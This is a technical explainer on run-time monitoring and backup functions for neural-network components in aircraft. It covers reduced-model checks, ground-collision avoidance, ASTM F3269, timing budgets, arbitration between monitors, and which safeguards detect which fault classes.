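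Suppose noise can shift each position by up to 1 metre, so the difference between two positions can be wrong by 2 metres, and the measured speed can be wrong by 0.1 metres a second. Over a comparison period of T seconds, D is then 2 + 0.1T metres. If a knock has turned the camera by one degree, the error in the sideways position shrinks by 0.87 metres a second as the aircraft approaches at 50 metres a second. This was too slow for a rate limit to catch, but a longer comparison can detect it:

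| Comparison period | Threshold D | Change caused by the camera error | Certain to detect above 2D | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 2.1 m | 0.9 m | 4.2 m | Possible |
| 3 s | 2.3 m | 2.6 m | 4.6 m | Possible |
| 6 s | 2.6 m | 5.24 m | 5.2 m | Certain |
| 10 s | 3.0 m | 8.7 m | 6.0 m | Certain |

Halving the speed error would shorten the time to certain detection only from 5.9 to 5.2 seconds. Halving the position noise would shorten it to 3.0 seconds, because noise makes up most of D. A better model is therefore worthwhile only when model error makes up most of D. Each effect added to the model may also need another sensor, which can fail, and engineers have to show that the smaller D holds in all the conditions the aircraft may meet. If they set D too low, for instance because there were no strong gusts during the test flights, the monitor will raise false alarms again.

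Slower drifts take longer periods to detect, and detection is never certain for a drift slower than 0.2 metres a second, because 2D grows at that rate. The comparison also does not detect a constant error. If the network marks a parallel taxiway of similar size as the runway from the first image, every position is wrong by the same distance, and the changes in position still match the measured speed. If the network switches from the runway to the taxiway during the approach, the jump in position raises an alarm immediately.

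### Independent monitoring of flight control laws

*Flight control laws* are the programs that turn a pilot's or autopilot's demand into commands for the elevator, ailerons and rudder. Separately written versions of these programs usually follow the same requirements, as on the A330, so they share any mistake in those requirements. *Evaluation of an Independent Flight Control Law Monitor*, a 2024 conference paper by Hübener, Luckner and Weber, tests a monitor that has its own requirements. EASA funded the work.

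Three of the monitor's 24 checks compare outputs. A much simpler control law, the *direct mode*, calculates its own elevator, aileron and rudder commands from the same demand, and the monitor raises an alarm if the normal law's commands differ too much from these. The other checks test whether the aircraft's behaviour or the commands are plausible. For example, if the pilot moves the stick more than halfway to the right in normal flight and the aircraft rolls right at less than 3.4 degrees a second, the monitor flags roll control as failing.

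The team had no collection of real requirement errors, so they imitated the possible effects of such errors in a simulated regional jet. They made commands run to their limits, froze them, or switched on protections at the wrong time. Each of the 26 failures would be catastrophic in at least one of the flight conditions they chose. These are some of the results from 857 tests:

| Simulated failure | Detected | Most effective checks |
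|---|---|---|
| Elevator command runs quickly to its limit | 100% | Command comparison, flight limits |
| Elevator command freezes | 92% | Trim check (58% alone) |
| Aileron command freezes | 80% | Response to roll demand |
| Overspeed protection switches on wrongly | 67% | Several, each below 70% |
| Pitch protection switches on wrongly | 37.5% | Direction of pitch movement |

Comparing commands worked best for runaway commands, usually detecting them well before the aircraft reached a flight limit. A frozen aileron was easier to detect from the aircraft's response. Hübener and colleagues conclude that the monitor effectively detects every failure except the wrongly activated pitch protection. That seems generous for the overspeed protection, where the monitor missed a third of the cases.

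The comparison missed the pitch failure because its threshold was high. The aircraft stopped responding to pitch demands, but in steady flight it stayed within all its limits, and the elevator commands differed too little to exceed the threshold. A lower threshold would have caused more false alarms. Some checks also had a persistence time, which often prevented detection. These checks switch off outside normal flight, and the failure often pushed the aircraft out of normal flight before the time had run out.

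The team ran another 1,348 tests that included gusts, turbulence and abrupt manoeuvres but no failures. The check on the direction of pitch movement gave false alarms in 15.5% of the tests of normal operation. Hübener and colleagues therefore recommend a smaller set of 12 checks without it. But that check was the only one that detected the wrongly activated pitch protection, so the smaller set would miss that failure unless the team improved another check.

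The smaller set also exceeds the team's own limit of 10⁻⁵ false alarms per flight hour, although each check meets it separately. Weighting the published percentages by how often such gusts and manoeuvres occur gives a rate of at least 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for the whole set. This minimum assumes that all the checks that respond to a disturbance do so in the same tests. If no two checks respond in the same test, the rate is about 2.2 × 10⁻⁵.

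### Oscillating control surfaces on the A380

The Airbus A380 has a monitor that uses a reduced model to predict the response to a command. A faulty electronic component can add a regular oscillation to the signals that control an actuator, the hydraulic device that moves a control surface. The surface then shakes, which can overload the structure. Engineers have to strengthen the aircraft against any oscillation that the monitor can't detect in time, so a more sensitive monitor saves weight.

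The flight control computer detects the oscillation in four steps:

1. It feeds the position command into a model of the actuator.
2. The model calculates where the control surface should be.
3. The computer subtracts this from the measured position to get the residual.
4. It counts how often the residual crosses a threshold in alternating directions, and raises an alarm after a set number of crossings within a short time.

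Counting prevents a single large model error, such as one during an abrupt manoeuvre, from causing an alarm. In simplified form, the model calculates the actuator's speed as

speed = V · √((P − F/S) / P₀),

where V is the speed that the command would produce at the reference pressure P₀ with no load, P is the actual hydraulic pressure, F is the opposing force and S is the piston's area. The computer doesn't know P and F exactly. Keijzer, Engelbrecht and colleagues (2023), in *A sliding mode observer approach to oscillatory fault detection in commercial aircraft*, use a pressure range of 15 to 29 newtons per square millimetre and a reference of 21. With no load, the true speed can then be anywhere from 85% to 118% of V. Such errors go into D.

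Keijzer and colleagues developed a method that calculates upper and lower bounds on its own prediction error at every step, assuming the actuator is healthy. If the lower bound rises above the upper one, no healthy actuator could have produced the measurements, and the method raises an alarm. They prove that it gives no false alarms if their limit on the model error, θ, is correct. They also prove that it detects any fault whose effect on the actuator's speed exceeds 2θ for long enough, the same factor of two as in the runway example.

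In simulation, the new method and the A380's were about equally sensitive to slow oscillations. Above three oscillations a second, an oscillation had to be two to three times as large for the A380's method to detect it. The new method takes only 120 simple operations per update, so it suits the modest processors in flight control computers.

The monitor gave no false alarms in 96,000 simulations, but those simulations drew the uncertain values from the same ranges that the proof assumes. Recordings from real flights are a better test of whether θ is large enough. Keijzer and colleagues had 109 minutes of recordings, which also produced no false alarms, but this shows with 95% confidence only that the false-alarm rate is below about 1.7 an hour. The evidence that θ is large enough therefore has to come mostly from how engineers derived it.

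Airbus uses a newer method on the A350, based on filters that estimate unknown quantities, such as the air load, during flight. This makes the prediction more accurate, but the filter may also treat part of a real oscillation as a change in load, which shrinks the residual. Xue and Yao (2019), in *Oscillatory Failure Detection for Flight Control System Using Voting and Comparing Monitors*, object that model-based methods can't cover every source of oscillation. The A380's monitor, for instance, relies on the command being correct. If the command oscillates, the model and the control surface oscillate together and the residual stays small, so another monitor has to check the command.

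### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

A ground-collision avoidance system projects a path. It would give too many alarms if it projected only the aircraft's present course, because pilots often fly towards a hill and turn away in good time. The system therefore projects the escape manoeuvres and waits until the last one is about to become unsafe. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS details*, which documents open-source software for this purpose, describes the steps:

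1. From the aircraft's position, speed, bank angle, weight and the wind, the software predicts three escapes: a straight pull-up, a climbing turn to the left and one to the right. Each prediction is a series of points with a radius of uncertainty.
2. It looks up the highest terrain within that radius of each point.
3. It adds a buffer of a couple of hundred feet for errors in the position, the prediction and the terrain data, and for the time the computer needs to react.
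4. It marks an escape as unsafe if any of its points is lower than the terrain plus the buffer.
5. When all three are unsafe, it commands the one that stayed safe the longest.

By step 5, even the best escape cuts into the buffer. The buffer thus has the same role as D and must be larger than the model's errors.

The height at which the system acts depends on the dive. An aircraft that pulls up with a lift of n times its weight follows a curve with a radius of about v²/(g(n − 1)), where v is its speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 50 metres a second and n = 1.5, the radius is 510 metres. The aircraft loses about 8 metres of height levelling off from a 10-degree dive and 68 metres from a 30-degree dive. Over flat ground with a 60-metre buffer, the system would act at 68 metres for the 10-degree dive and 128 metres for the 30-degree dive. A fixed minimum height would have to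 be 128 metres to protect against both dives, and would cause many needless alarms on shallow descents.

The US Air Force has used Auto GCAS on F-16 fighters since late 2014. The system automatically rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. Before it entered service, a test programme made about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped to develop the system, puts the figures at 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground.

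This is the best operational evidence for any reduced model in this field. But the F-16 can escape unusually easily, because its powerful engine lets it climb steeply from almost anywhere. Small civil aircraft climb poorly and often have to turn as well.

In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) tested the collision avoidance system on a simulated Cessna 172. They ran 64,493 simulations over the hills and plains of southern California, with an autopilot that sometimes flew the aircraft towards the ground. The system activated 49,804 times, and the aircraft avoided the ground in 98.45% of those cases. Many of the failures happened near stall speed in very mountainous terrain.

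False alarms were a much bigger problem. Hook and colleagues ran the system on position data from 8,241 real flight segments by Cessna 172s, and it would have taken control at least once in 34% of them. It activated 6,757 times in 3,377 hours, or about twice an hour. This may somewhat overstate the rate of false alarms, because the bank angle had to be reconstructed from the recorded positions and some recordings contained false altitudes. The researchers also judged a few activations during emergency-landing practice to be justified.

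Most activations happened near airports, because landing aircraft fly towards the ground. The system ignores alarms within a rectangle around each runway, which roughly halved the number of activations in one month's data, but many aircraft still triggered it just outside the rectangle. A larger rectangle would remove more false alarms but also more protection. A landing on the taxiway would look like an ordinary landing, so ground-collision avoidance is of little help to the runway finder.

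The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* ranks preventing collisions third among its requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with normal flight. For example, the software switches itself off if it detects that its attitude data may be unreliable. Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust in Auto GCAS depended partly on the system not activating needlessly. This order of priorities suits an aircraft with a pilot who can take over or switch off an annoying system. On a pilotless aircraft, a monitor that switches itself off leaves the path generator unchecked, so the aircraft needs a second source of attitude data or a rule for ending the flight.

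### Thales's two-computer drone

The French company Thales checks a neural network's proposed path before the aircraft flies it. Aviation Week's *Thales Bets On Hybrid AI For Future Automation* describes this check on the UAS100, a long-range surveillance drone. One of the drone's test missions is to follow a car. Nobody can plan the route in advance because it depends on where the car goes, so Thales trained a network by *reinforcement learning*, in which the network tries many actions and learns from a score.

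The drone has two computers. The first is fast enough to run the network but has relatively low reliability. The second is slower, and its makers built it to a high design assurance level. They divide the work as follows:

1. The operator on the ground sends only the objective of the mission.
2. Once a second, the fast computer gives the network the current positions, and the network outputs a direction and a radius of curvature.
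3. The fast computer sends the resulting path to the high-assurance computer.
4. The high-assurance computer compares the path with the drone's performance and a database of obstacles.
5. If the drone can't fly the path, or the path conflicts with an obstacle, the computer rejects it.

The fast computer also generates emergency paths for ending the flight safely. The high-assurance computer always holds a database of these paths and checks them if something fails. Thales has flown the drone in Canada, where it followed cars and detected and avoided power lines.

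Little arithmetic is necessary to check a path of this kind. An aircraft with speed v needs a bank angle φ to fly a curve of radius R, with

tan φ = v²/(gR).

Suppose the cargo aircraft's path generator proposes a right turn with a 300-metre radius at 50 metres a second, which needs 40 degrees of bank, and a mast stands 200 metres ahead and 60 metres to the right. The centre of the turn is 300 metres to the right, so the mast is √(200² + 240²) = 312 metres from the centre and only 12 metres from the path. The required clearance is 50 metres, so the checker rejects the turn. A left turn with a 600-metre radius needs 23 degrees of bank and passes 90 metres from the mast, so the checker accepts it if the bank limit is at least 23 degrees.

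Baptiste Lefevre, who leads the technical work on autonomy at Thales's avionics business, puts the integrity of an AI system below 99%, while the probability of a catastrophic failure on this drone has to be one in 10 million or lower. The checker has to make up the difference. If 1% of the proposed paths were unsafe, the network would propose 36 unsafe paths an hour. To let through no more than one in 10 million hours, the checker could miss at most about three in a billion of them. The real requirement is less strict, since the network can correct a bad path a second later, before the drone reaches the obstacle. The checker's arithmetic can meet even the stricter figure. The risk lies in its obstacle database, which can't be that reliable because it may not include a crane put up last week.

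Thales regards the drone as a first step towards an autonomous airliner, which Lefevre says will arrive "maybe 2050 or maybe never". EASA approved the design of another Thales drone system in 2024. ASDNews' *Thales Obtains the 1st Design Verification Report for a Complete Drone System* (2024) reports that the company was still aiming to certify the UAS100.

### What a simple model misses

A reduced model can cause a false alarm when the aircraft deliberately performs a manoeuvre that the model omits. A common model predicts the rate of turn from the bank angle, as g · tan φ / v. At 50 metres a second and 5 degrees of bank, it predicts about 1 degree a second. But an aircraft landing in a crosswind may lower one wing and use the rudder to keep its nose pointing along the runway. It then banks without turning, so the residual is about 1 degree a second although nothing is wrong. Designers can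 add this manoeuvre to the model, raise the threshold during landing, or switch the check off, but switching it off leaves the function unmonitored when the aircraft is closest to the ground.

The models can also be wrong in ordinary manoeuvres. Hook and colleagues compared the predicted escapes with simulated flights. The predictions mostly matched well for straight climbs, but were less accurate for turns with a heavy load or in winds above 10 knots. In the worst case, a left turn in a 30-knot wind, the aircraft was 200 feet further to the side than the prediction allowed for, so the check would have used terrain data for the wrong place.

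Errors in shared data are harder to notice. AFRL notes that Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a digital terrain map. If the checker and the path generator use the same wrong GPS position, the checker will approve a path into a hill. Hübener and colleagues' monitor also relies on other equipment to remove false sensor values beforehand. Errors can also come from shared requirements. If a document gives the minimum clearance as 50 feet when its writer meant 50 metres, both the path generator and the checker will apply the wrong figure.

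A safe path can still be a poor decision. Thales's checker, as Aviation Week describes it, would accept a path that leads away from the car the drone is meant to follow, provided that the drone can fly it and no obstacle is in the way. The mission would then fail. A cargo aircraft that keeps choosing safe detours may run out of fuel, although every path passed the check. To catch this, the monitor needs a test of progress, such as whether the remaining fuel covers the distance to the nearest airfield.

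### Checking an answer and finding one

An obvious objection to reduced models is that one accurate enough to judge every output could replace the decision function, so the aircraft would not need a neural network. A less accurate model can't judge every output.

One reply is that a rough model can detect large errors without being able to do the job. The motion model in the runway example can't find a runway, because it needs a starting position from the runway finder, but it can reveal a sudden jump of 52 metres. The objection is partly right for the direct mode in Hübener and colleagues' monitor, since the aircraft can fly on this simpler law. Designers keep the normal law because it adds features such as protection against excessive speed.

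The stronger reply is that checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. If a path generator can select from 36 directions and 10 radii every second, a ten-second path has 360¹⁰, or about 4 × 10²⁵, possibilities. Good planning software skips nearly all of them, but it still has to search and to account for fuel, time and the purpose of the flight. The checker only has to test the ten arcs of the path it receives, and it can do so without information about why the network selected them.

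Thales is applying the same idea to air traffic control. Its current software searches for new routes when two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other, but it can't examine every possibility and may miss solutions. In the new version, a neural network suggests promising headings. The conventional software searches among those and gives the controller a solution it has validated. In training, the network learned to solve 99% of the conflicts, which Thales's Andrei Purica says "is not enough" by itself.

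The checks can also stay small if each one covers a single danger. Hook and Skoog, in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, prefer separate simple monitors for terrain, other aircraft and airspace boundaries to one complex monitor, because simple monitors are more robust and easier to verify. The aircraft then needs a rule for what to do when two monitors require different manoeuvres.

All of this requires engineers to specify what makes an answer acceptable. They can do this for a path, which must stay clear of terrain and traffic and be within the aircraft's ability to fly. It is harder for the runway finder. Given a claimed position, a conventional program can calculate where the runway's edges should appear in the image and look for straight lines there, which is easier than searching the whole image. But a taxiway also has straight edges, so the checker would have to tell a runway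 from a taxiway in a camera image, which is the problem the designers needed the neural network to solve.

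## Switching to a backup function after an alarm

A checker that could tell a runway from a taxiway would stop the aircraft from steering by a wrong position, but would leave it flying its approach at 50 metres a second without a correct one. An alarm therefore helps only if a backup function can still take control and keep the aircraft safe, which is the purpose of run-time assurance.

### The four trusted parts of ASTM F3269-21

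The standards organisation ASTM International describes this architecture in ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), or F3269-21 for short. It wrote the standard mainly for unmanned aircraft. The decision function, which the standard calls a "complex function", sits among four other parts:

| Part | What it does | Main rules | Example in the cargo aircraft |
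|---|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Checks data before the monitor and the backup use them | Check the format and range of untrusted data, and check all data against other measurements | Compares satellite altitude with air pressure |
| Safety monitor | Decides which function controls the output | Select exactly one source at any time | Tests each proposed path against the terrain |
| Switch | Connects the selected source | Obey only the monitor | Passes one path to the autopilot |
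| Backup function | Keeps the aircraft safe after an alarm | Use only trusted data, and have an output ready when selected | Turns away from a hill |

Designers have to assure all four parts, but not the decision function. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped write the 2021 edition, explain in *ASTM F3269* that the four parts need the assurance level that the decision function's task would require. If a wrong path could destroy the aircraft, each part needs DAL A. This is affordable only if the parts are much simpler than the function they protect.

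A human can be either the untrusted function or the backup. In the standard's ground-collision example, the pilot is the untrusted function and an autopilot is the backup. In another example, a learning autopilot has an automatic backup, and the pilot is the backup for both, which a pilotless aircraft lacks.

The standard sets an inner limit, the *trigger threshold*, at which the monitor switches to the backup, and an outer limit that the aircraft must never cross. The system has worked as long as the backup keeps the aircraft from crossing the outer limit, even if it can't bring the aircraft back inside the threshold.

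Designers also have to work out where the protection exists. Let R₁, R₂ and so on be the sets of conditions in which each backup demonstrably keeps the aircraft safe, and M₁, M₂ and so on the sets in which each monitor demonstrably detects misbehaviour. The covered conditions are

(R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …),

where ∪ means "in at least one of" and ∩ means "in both". The aircraft may rely on the architecture only there. But the formula would count a condition as covered if the only working monitor detected terrain and the only working backup avoided traffic. Nagarajan and colleagues word the rule more carefully and require a monitor that can trigger a *suitable* backup.

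ASTM listed the 2021 edition as active in March 2026, and a document history from June 2026 shows no later edition. In January 2025 ASTM began work on a separate guide to failures that arise in flight. The draft, ASTM's *WorkItem WK93681* (2025), notes that no standard yet offers ways to monitor such failures and reduce their effects. Schirmer, Torens and colleagues similarly complain in *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems* that existing standards specify what a monitor must achieve but not how to build one.

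### How far from a hazard the alarm must come

The 2017 edition of the standard covered timing in more detail. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), a marked-up comparison of the two editions, shows the text that the revision removed. That text adds up the delays in sensing, deciding and starting the backup, the time the backup needs for its manoeuvre, and a safety buffer.

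Suppose the path generator steers the cargo aircraft straight at a long ridge at 50 metres a second, and the backup makes the same turn as at the geofence, with 30 degrees of bank, to fly parallel to the ridge. With plausible values for each delay, the budget is:

| Step | Time | Distance towards the ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing: data reach the monitor | 0.2 s | 10 m |
| Persistence time: five violations in a row | 0.5 s | 25 m |
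| Decision: the monitor selects a backup | 0.1 s | 5 m |
| Switching: the backup takes control | 0.2 s | 10 m |
| Rolling to 30 degrees of bank | 2 s | 100 m |
| Turning through 90 degrees | 13.9 s | 441 m |
| Safety buffer | – | 100 m |
| Total | 16.9 s | 691 m |

The monitor's threshold must therefore be at least 691 metres from the ridge. The electronics use only one of the 17 seconds, so a faster computer would hardly help. Banking 45 degrees instead of 30 would reduce this distance by 136 metres, even though the roll takes a second longer. The calculation must also cover the worst state the aircraft could be in when an alarm comes. If it is already banking 30 degrees the wrong way, the roll takes four seconds instead of two.

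The backup may also fail to respond. Schirmer and colleagues give the example of a rule that the aircraft must gain height within three seconds of a command to climb. A monitor could use such a rule to detect a failed backup and switch to another, but the aircraft would fly 150 metres in those three seconds. A designer who relies on the second backup must set the first alarm at least 841 metres from the ridge.

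A threshold set for the worst case causes unnecessary alarms the rest of the time. A monitor can avoid many of them by predicting the aircraft's path, as ground-collision avoidance does. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes a general form of this prediction, *real-time reachability*, whose calculation must finish within its share of the time budget.

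Buffers can be small in practice. Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* shows a collision-avoidance test in which a small drone flew at 45 knots with a 100-foot buffer, a distance it would cover in 1.3 seconds.

### Choosing a backup

The backup doesn't have to complete the mission. It only has to keep the aircraft safe, which usually allows a much simpler function. The best choice depends on what has failed and where the aircraft is:

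| Backup | What it needs | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course and height | Attitude, airspeed and altitude | Open airspace, for a short time | Terrain or traffic ahead |
| Climb | Engine power and clear air above | On approach, or ahead of low terrain | Steep terrain, or an engine failure |
| Return to the departure airfield | Position, fuel and a way to land | Cruise, after losing a function that only the mission needs | If landing needs the failed function |
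| Fly a stored emergency path | Accurate position and a current map | Routes that engineers have checked | New obstacles, or winds the path does not allow for |
| Land at once | Open ground within reach | Unpopulated areas | Towns, forest or rough water |

Suppose the cargo aircraft climbs at 5 metres a second. It needs 1,500 metres of forward flight to gain 150 metres, compared with 441 metres for the turn. The climb needs less room than the turn only if the aircraft has to gain less than 44 metres. The monitor therefore needs a separate threshold for each backup. Holding course is useful when a function may recover within seconds, but the aircraft eventually needs somewhere to land.

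A fault that disables the decision function must not also disable the backup. If the aircraft is using its camera because it has lost the satellite signal, a backup that relies on satellite navigation to return to the airfield can't work. Brat and Pai recommend this independence for backups as well as for monitors. Stored emergency paths, like those on the Thales drone, need particular care because the aircraft still needs a trustworthy position to follow one.

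Landing immediately may mean sacrificing the aircraft. The German Aerospace Center designed a low-flying cargo drone whose monitor ends the flight if the drone crosses its geofence, so it can't reach a populated area. This protects people on the ground only if the area inside the fence is nearly empty.

NASA has also studied systems that choose among several backups. Ancel (2022) describes a system that assesses several kinds of hazard independently of the autopilot, selects a response, changes the autopilot's mode if necessary and informs the remote operator. In later flight tests, commands from such a system directed the aircraft automatically (Ancel, 2024). Changing the autopilot's mode is enough only if the autopilot still works.

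### Switching off during the landing flare

The simplest response to an alarm is to switch the function off. During the *flare*, the last few seconds of a landing, when the aircraft raises its nose to slow its descent, this can be as dangerous as a wrong output.

On a 3-degree approach at 50 metres a second, the cargo aircraft sinks 2.6 metres a second. If the monitor disconnects the guidance 7 metres above the runway and nothing replaces it, the aircraft hits the ground 2.7 seconds later without flaring. Designers typically build the landing gear of small aircraft for a descent of 2 to 3 metres a second, so the impact could break the gear. Freezing the last elevator command is no better, because halfway through the flare that command points the nose up, and holding it can make the aircraft climb, lose speed and stall.

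A go-around also needs height. The aircraft sinks 2.6 metres during the one second of sensing, persistence, decision and switching. If the engine then takes two seconds to build up power, it sinks another 5.2 metres. It sinks a further 1.7 metres while levelling off with a lift of 1.2 times its weight. Below about 10 metres, the wheels will therefore touch the ground before the aircraft climbs away. The aircraft can probably survive that on the runway, but perhaps not on the grass beside it. The monitor has to detect a wrong runway position before the aircraft reaches this height.

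A better backup in the flare would finish the landing. Inertial sensors can carry the last good position forward while a radio altimeter measures the height above the runway. A sideways speed error of 0.1 metres a second makes the position drift by only 0.4 metres in the last four seconds. The backup has to start from a position from before the first violation, because with a persistence time of half a second, the five most recent positions are suspect. It also has to be running before the alarm, because there is no time to start it afterwards.

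ASTM allows both kinds of backup, which it calls "fail safe" and "fail functional". Brat and Pai recommend that engineers verify the backup from every state in which the monitor might switch to it. A go-around would fail this test during the flare, so the monitor needs to select different backups at different heights.

### When to return control

If the monitor returns control as soon as the backup has turned the aircraft parallel to the ridge, a path generator that still selects the route through the ridge will turn back towards it. Suppose it rolls to 30 degrees of bank in two seconds before the monitor takes over again and brings the aircraft back to its parallel course. This takes eight seconds and moves the aircraft about 43 metres closer to the ridge, so two repetitions use up most of the 100-metre buffer.

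Engineers call such repeated switching *chattering*. ASTM recommends preventing it and also requires that a switch cause no harmful jolt, for instance when the backup commands 30 degrees of bank to the right and the path generator 20 to the left. A designer can impose several conditions before the decision function gets control back:

- The aircraft is well inside the trigger threshold, for example 1,000 metres from the ridge instead of 691.
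- The function's proposed outputs have passed every check for a set time, such as ten seconds, while the backup was flying.
- The function has not already lost control more than a permitted number of times on this flight.

The check on proposed outputs is the most important of these, because the aircraft's safe position shows only that the backup works. The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system returns control as soon as the aircraft is clear of the terrain. This suits a pilot who was briefly disoriented, but a fixed neural network that sees the same scene will make the same mistake again.

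The 2017 edition distinguished *temporary* backups, which return control to the decision function, from *terminal* ones, which keep it until the flight ends. It also treated repeated use of a backup during one mission as a possible sign that the decision function was performing badly. The 2021 edition dropped both passages, although they are useful advice for pilotless aircraft. For example, after a second alarm, the cargo aircraft could keep the backup in control and fly to the nearest suitable airfield.

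### When monitors demand different manoeuvres

Separate monitors for terrain, traffic and airspace can command opposite manoeuvres. ASTM requires an *arbitrator* to choose among them and leaves its design to the manufacturer.

NASA developed one solution, the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA). Mark Skoog, who led the work, explains it in Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021):

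1. Each monitor watches for one hazard and calculates the consequence of not getting control.
2. It weights that consequence by "rules of behavior", which regulators can set and which may differ between a desert and a city.
3. A selector called the "moral compass" gives control to the monitor with the highest consequence.
4. When the hazard has passed, the original function gets control back.

For an unmanned aircraft, Skoog classes a collision with another aircraft as loss of life, a collision with the ground as loss of property, and flying too close to other traffic as a matter of behaviour. Traffic avoidance therefore takes priority over terrain avoidance. This ranking would have to change for an air taxi, where hitting the ground also kills people, and it is questionable for a cargo aircraft flying over a town.

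Choosing the highest consequence can give a poor result if each monitor proposes only its favourite manoeuvre. Suppose the cargo aircraft has a ridge on its right and another aircraft approaching from its left:

| Manoeuvre | Traffic monitor | Terrain monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Collision | Safe |
| Turn right | Safe, preferred | Hits the ridge |
| Climb straight ahead | Safe | Safe |

If the traffic monitor commands only a right turn and that command is selected, the aircraft hits the ridge, although climbing would have avoided both hazards. Skoog's diagram of the later version of EVAA includes a list of unusable manoeuvres ranked by consequence, which could help the selector choose the climb. The weighting should also account for probability. Otherwise, a remote chance of a mid-air collision could outrank near-certain impact with the ground.

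According to Hook and Skoog, EVAA has a second switch for emergencies in which the system's integrity degrades. It lets a forced-landing function plan the route while the other safety monitors continue to guard against terrain and traffic.

Skoog told Aviation Week that the system used the same code to avoid aircraft, terrain, obstacles and restricted airspace. This leaves less code to verify, but a mistake in it could disable all of these protections at once (a common-mode failure), even though the monitors have separate functions.

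The evidence for EVAA is promising but limited. NASA began flight tests in May 2017 and flew cases involving a 600-foot obstacle and a no-fly zone in which the monitors conflicted. According to NASA, the pandemic prevented the team from completing flight tests of the later version, so they used simulators. NASA reports that the system avoided mid-air collisions at a rate well above the standards then under consideration for small drones. It also reports that the forced-landing function matched or exceeded human pilots in rural and wilderness areas, but it gives no figures for either result. The defence company Shield AI (2025) has since worked with Skoog on a similar architecture and reports rapid progress through simulation and flight testing.

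### Whether a backup excuses a poor decision function

Brat and Pai recommend that the backup function cover all foreseeable operating conditions, that its availability match the severity of the hazard, and that switching to it not make the aircraft unstable. They also recommend that the aircraft record the monitor's data so that engineers can check it after a flight for early signs of trouble. They wrote partly to inform the FAA, and checked their recommendations against the ASTM standard.

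ASTM presents run-time assurance as an alternative to assuring the decision function during design, although it warns designers not to use it to make up for a poor function. Brat and Pai disagree, holding that the decision function keeps all its assurance obligations. They argue that safety depends on the whole system, and that a well-developed function is a further defence against interactions nobody foresaw.

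The FAA's two-failure calculation, applied to the backup, supports their caution. Suppose the backup fails in one of every 1,000 uses. If the path generator needs the backup once every 10 hours, the backup will fail when needed once every 10,000 hours, a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. To meet the limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for a hazardous failure condition, the path generator must need the backup at most once every 10,000 hours. Designers therefore still need evidence of how often the decision function goes wrong. False alarms add to the risk if the backup manoeuvre is dangerous.

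### Slowing and stopping a learned taxiing function

The aerospace company Collins tested the architecture on a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration with three monitors that each estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline. The system uses satellite navigation by default, conventional image processing if the satellite signal is missing or less accurate, and inertial sensors if neither works.

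As a backup, the monitor can order the aircraft to slow down or halt, depending on its current distance from the centreline and where it would come to rest. Slowing down gives the network time to improve its estimate and shortens the stopping distance. With braking of 1 metre per second squared, an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second needs 12.5 metres to stop. If its heading is 10 degrees off, it moves 2.2 metres sideways in that distance. At half the speed, it needs 3.1 metres and moves only 0.5 metres sideways. Slowing down also avoids unnecessary stops on the runway, where another aircraft may be about to land.

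Before the aircraft resumes normal speed, a fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data. If it does, that is a reason to rely on the network again, in addition to the aircraft being back near the centreline.

The team deliberately used badly trained networks. One had been trained only on morning images and had to steer at 16:00, and another only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both cases, but does not say how many runs, missed detections or unnecessary stops there were. The result shows that the architecture could contain a seriously defective network in at least these cases, but not how reliably it does so.

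Taxiing is also an easy case because the aircraft can stop. Collins listed the decision to land or go around as another problem for the same architecture. In that case, the backup has to keep the aircraft flying.

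## What the layers achieve together, what they cost, and what regulators credit

A backup function can act only on faults that some monitor detects. The table below shows how well each of the five safeguards detects the seven fault classes. "Caught" means a well-designed safeguard detects most faults of that class, "partly" means it fails to detect a large share, and "missed" means it detects few or none.

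### Which safeguard catches which fault

| Fault class | Self-tests | Integrity checks | Redundancy | Domain bounds | Reduced model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent hardware fault | Caught: the known answer comes out wrong | Partly: matrix sums cover only multiplications | Caught: the other channels differ | Partly: only extreme outputs | Partly: only errors above the threshold |
| Transient hardware fault | Missed: no trace remains | Caught: memory codes and matrix sums cover live data | Caught: rarely hits two channels at once | Partly: only extreme outputs | Partly: only errors above the threshold |
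| Corrupted data | Partly: damaged weights, but not images | Caught: CRCs and time checks | Caught: if each channel has its own copy | Partly: only values beyond a limit | Partly: jumps, but not small errors |
| Sensor fault | Partly: a dead camera, but not a turned one | Partly: a frozen image, but not a turned camera | Caught: unless the sensors fail alike | Partly: blur or darkness, but not a turned camera | Partly: jumps and drifts, but not a constant error |
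| Coding error | Missed: the same code produced the stored answer | Partly: only impossible values | Partly: separately written programs share some mistakes | Partly: only extreme outputs | Partly: not if both follow the same wrong requirement |
| Use outside the domain | Missed: the test input is a stored one | Missed: the data are intact | Partly: different networks can all fail in the dark | Caught: if a sensor can measure the condition | Partly: only implausible outputs |
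| Learned error inside the domain | Missed: the network reproduces its own mistake | Missed: the data are intact | Partly: networks share errors, different sensors fewer | Partly: only extreme commands | Partly: jumps and unsafe paths, but not a constant error |

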